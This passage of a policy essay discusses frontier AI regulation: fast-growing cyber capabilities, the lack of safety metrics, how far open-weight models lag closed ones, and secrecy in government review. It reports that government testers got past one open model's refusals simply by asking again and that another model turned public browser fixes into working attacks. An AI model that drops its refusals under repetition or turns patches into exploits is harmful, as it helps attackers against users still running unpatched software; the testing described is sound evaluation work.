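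Rules for particular industries remain useful. The FAA can refuse to allow a neural network in a cockpit without deciding whether the same network is safe for helping with homework. Some duties on developers apply however a model is used, such as securing its weights, keeping records of agents' actions and reporting incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which they think would help however AI develops.

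### Capability changes within months

In February 2026 the UK institute estimated how fast AI was improving at cyberattacks by measuring the length of task, in human expert time, that a model could complete 80% of the time. That length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Three months earlier, the institute had estimated that it doubled every eight months.

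If such a trend continues, the growth over t months is

growth = 2^(t ÷ doubling time)

Most measures in the SAFE AI Act draft would take effect only 18 months after the law passed. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every eight months, as estimated in November, it would grow about fivefold in that time. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it would grow about 14-fold. Legislators who relied on the November estimate would then have prepared for much weaker models than the ones they got.

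Rapid improvement in frontier AI weakens compute thresholds, certificates for a fixed design, and technical standards that take years to write. Duties on companies hold up better because they need not refer to any particular model. An examiner who works on site at a developer can also turn to the next training run as soon as it begins.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments built the nuclear nonproliferation system once, whereas AI controls would need constant rebuilding. That is a serious drawback, but a control that lasts six months can still be worth having. Horowitz and Kahn say similarly that export controls give the government time, and that what matters is how it uses that time.

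### Nobody agrees how to measure safe operation

AI has no safety metric equivalent to aviation's deaths per passenger boarding or the power grid's hours without power. The Technology Policy Institute finds that "AI safety" means at least four different things in different communities, so summits and bills "talk past each other". CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) observes that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale.

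A regulator cannot use estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe to approve a model in the way that the FAA uses failure rates. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a sound probability needs either a record of similar cases, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker. AI catastrophes have neither, and forecasters' estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more. The limits of testing make the problem worse, because even a long record without failures provides little evidence about rare ones.

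Secret tests would solve only part of the problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, and regulators, journalists and investors who react to test scores. One experiment hid the test questions and how much each ability counted. Scores then matched customers' satisfaction more closely on most tests, but less closely on a few. The simulation is simplified and meant to suggest hypotheses, so it cannot predict how the NSA's classified benchmark will perform. It illustrates why a test that developers cannot study may still measure the wrong thing.

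Dave and colleagues also note that aviation and clinical trials support their measurements with compulsory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports. These measures can begin without an agreed safety score and could help produce one, as decades of counting crashes did in aviation.

### How far open models lag behind

Several groups now measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, and the latest figure is six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Epoch AI, an American research organisation, reported this figure in *Open-weight models* on October 16, 2026, after testing GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Government testers in Britain and the United States had examined its predecessor, GLM-5.2, that summer. CAISI (2026) compared GLM-5.2, released in June, with closed models from the previous December and February.

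| Published | Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Overall capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Overall capability | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Cyber capability | About 4 months |
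| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |

The methods differ too much for the table to show whether the lag is growing. By the UK institute's own measure, the lag has narrowed from the 6–10 months it found for most of 2025. Estimates also depend on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8–10 months on private questions and 4–6 months on public ones. Open models may do better on public questions because some of those questions were in their training data.

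The gap in ability can also widen while the lag in months stays the same. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every eight months, a model six months behind can handle tasks about 60% as long as the leader's. If it doubles every 4.7 months, they are only about 40% as long. The UK institute warned in July that its results did not show whether open models would match the unusually large jump that closed models had made in April.

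The lag mainly weakens restrictions on hosted models. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, so at a lag of six to seven months an open model would match its cyber abilities around the end of 2026. The 18-day shutdown kept defenders from using the better tool for about a tenth of that period. Once a comparable open model exists, attackers can run it without the developer's filters. One open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused requests, but the British testers got past the refusals by asking again. A run of their simulated attack cost an estimated $1.19 with that model, compared with about $85 with the older closed models they used for comparison.

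Defenders may need most of the lead to fix vulnerabilities. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. This is a problem for resilience as well as restriction, because publishing a fix can now help attackers before it protects users.

The White House's review reportedly leaves out open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026). If so, it misses the models that nobody can withdraw after release. Extending the review to open models would help with American ones, but it could not compel Z.ai, the Chinese company that develops the strongest open model.

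Chip controls are less affected. Just Security puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months and attributes it partly to the American advantage in computing power. Early access for defenders also remains valuable, because it is useful when a lead is temporary.

### Racing, secrecy and action without rules

Some critics accept that AI can be dangerous but fear the consequences of governments calling it strategic. RUSI uses "securitisation" to mean treating an issue as so urgent that a small group can decide it without the usual debate and disclosure. RUSI's example is the American review of models before release, which depends on a classified threshold. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but its legal powers to do so are published.

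RUSI warns that such secrecy leaves companies to bargain with officials one at a time and allies unsure whether they will lose access. It also expects American restrictions to encourage rival projects. A group of British companies, including BAE Systems, has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and Singapore's national programme builds on the Chinese model Qwen. These projects are weak evidence of the effect of American policy, because governments had their own reasons for pursuing them. Since June, though, ministers seeking funding for such projects can cite a real case of losing access overnight.

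Hatz describes a study that combined arms races with competition over patents and found closely matched rivals particularly dangerous. It also found that spending on safety could increase risk by encouraging a developer to release an immature system sooner. Another work in Hatz's review argues that secrecy leads to worse decisions inside organisations and damages the trust they need to cooperate with each other. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagree over whether the race itself is the main danger, but agree that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI.

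In a 2025 reply in War on the Rocks, a longtime critic of government secrecy argued that transparency cannot stop Chinese spies and that the most dangerous models need military-grade protection. This is a good argument only for keeping model weights secret, since the rules for reviewing them can still be published.

Governments already treat AI as strategic, whatever anyone calls it. In 2026 the US government intervened over models from both Anthropic and OpenAI without a statute written for frontier AI. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects politicians to take control once a danger becomes visible, because companies can offer only probabilities and officials want certainty.

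On this evidence, dropping the strategic label would do little to reduce secrecy, because the export and procurement laws that officials used would remain. The label does make those laws easier to invoke, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security, so the critics are right to resist applying it to every AI system. But a law with published limits would constrain officials more than dropping the label would.

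Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) suggests that officials could keep the detailed tests classified but publish a simple threshold for computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Chip export rules already use public measures of speed. A public threshold would go out of date, as the 40-bit limit on encryption keys did, but outsiders could at least see when it had.

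Published rules would do less to slow a race. They could guarantee allies notice before a shutdown and a way to keep essential services running, which would weaken one reason for building a rival model, but they would not change China's reasons for building its own.
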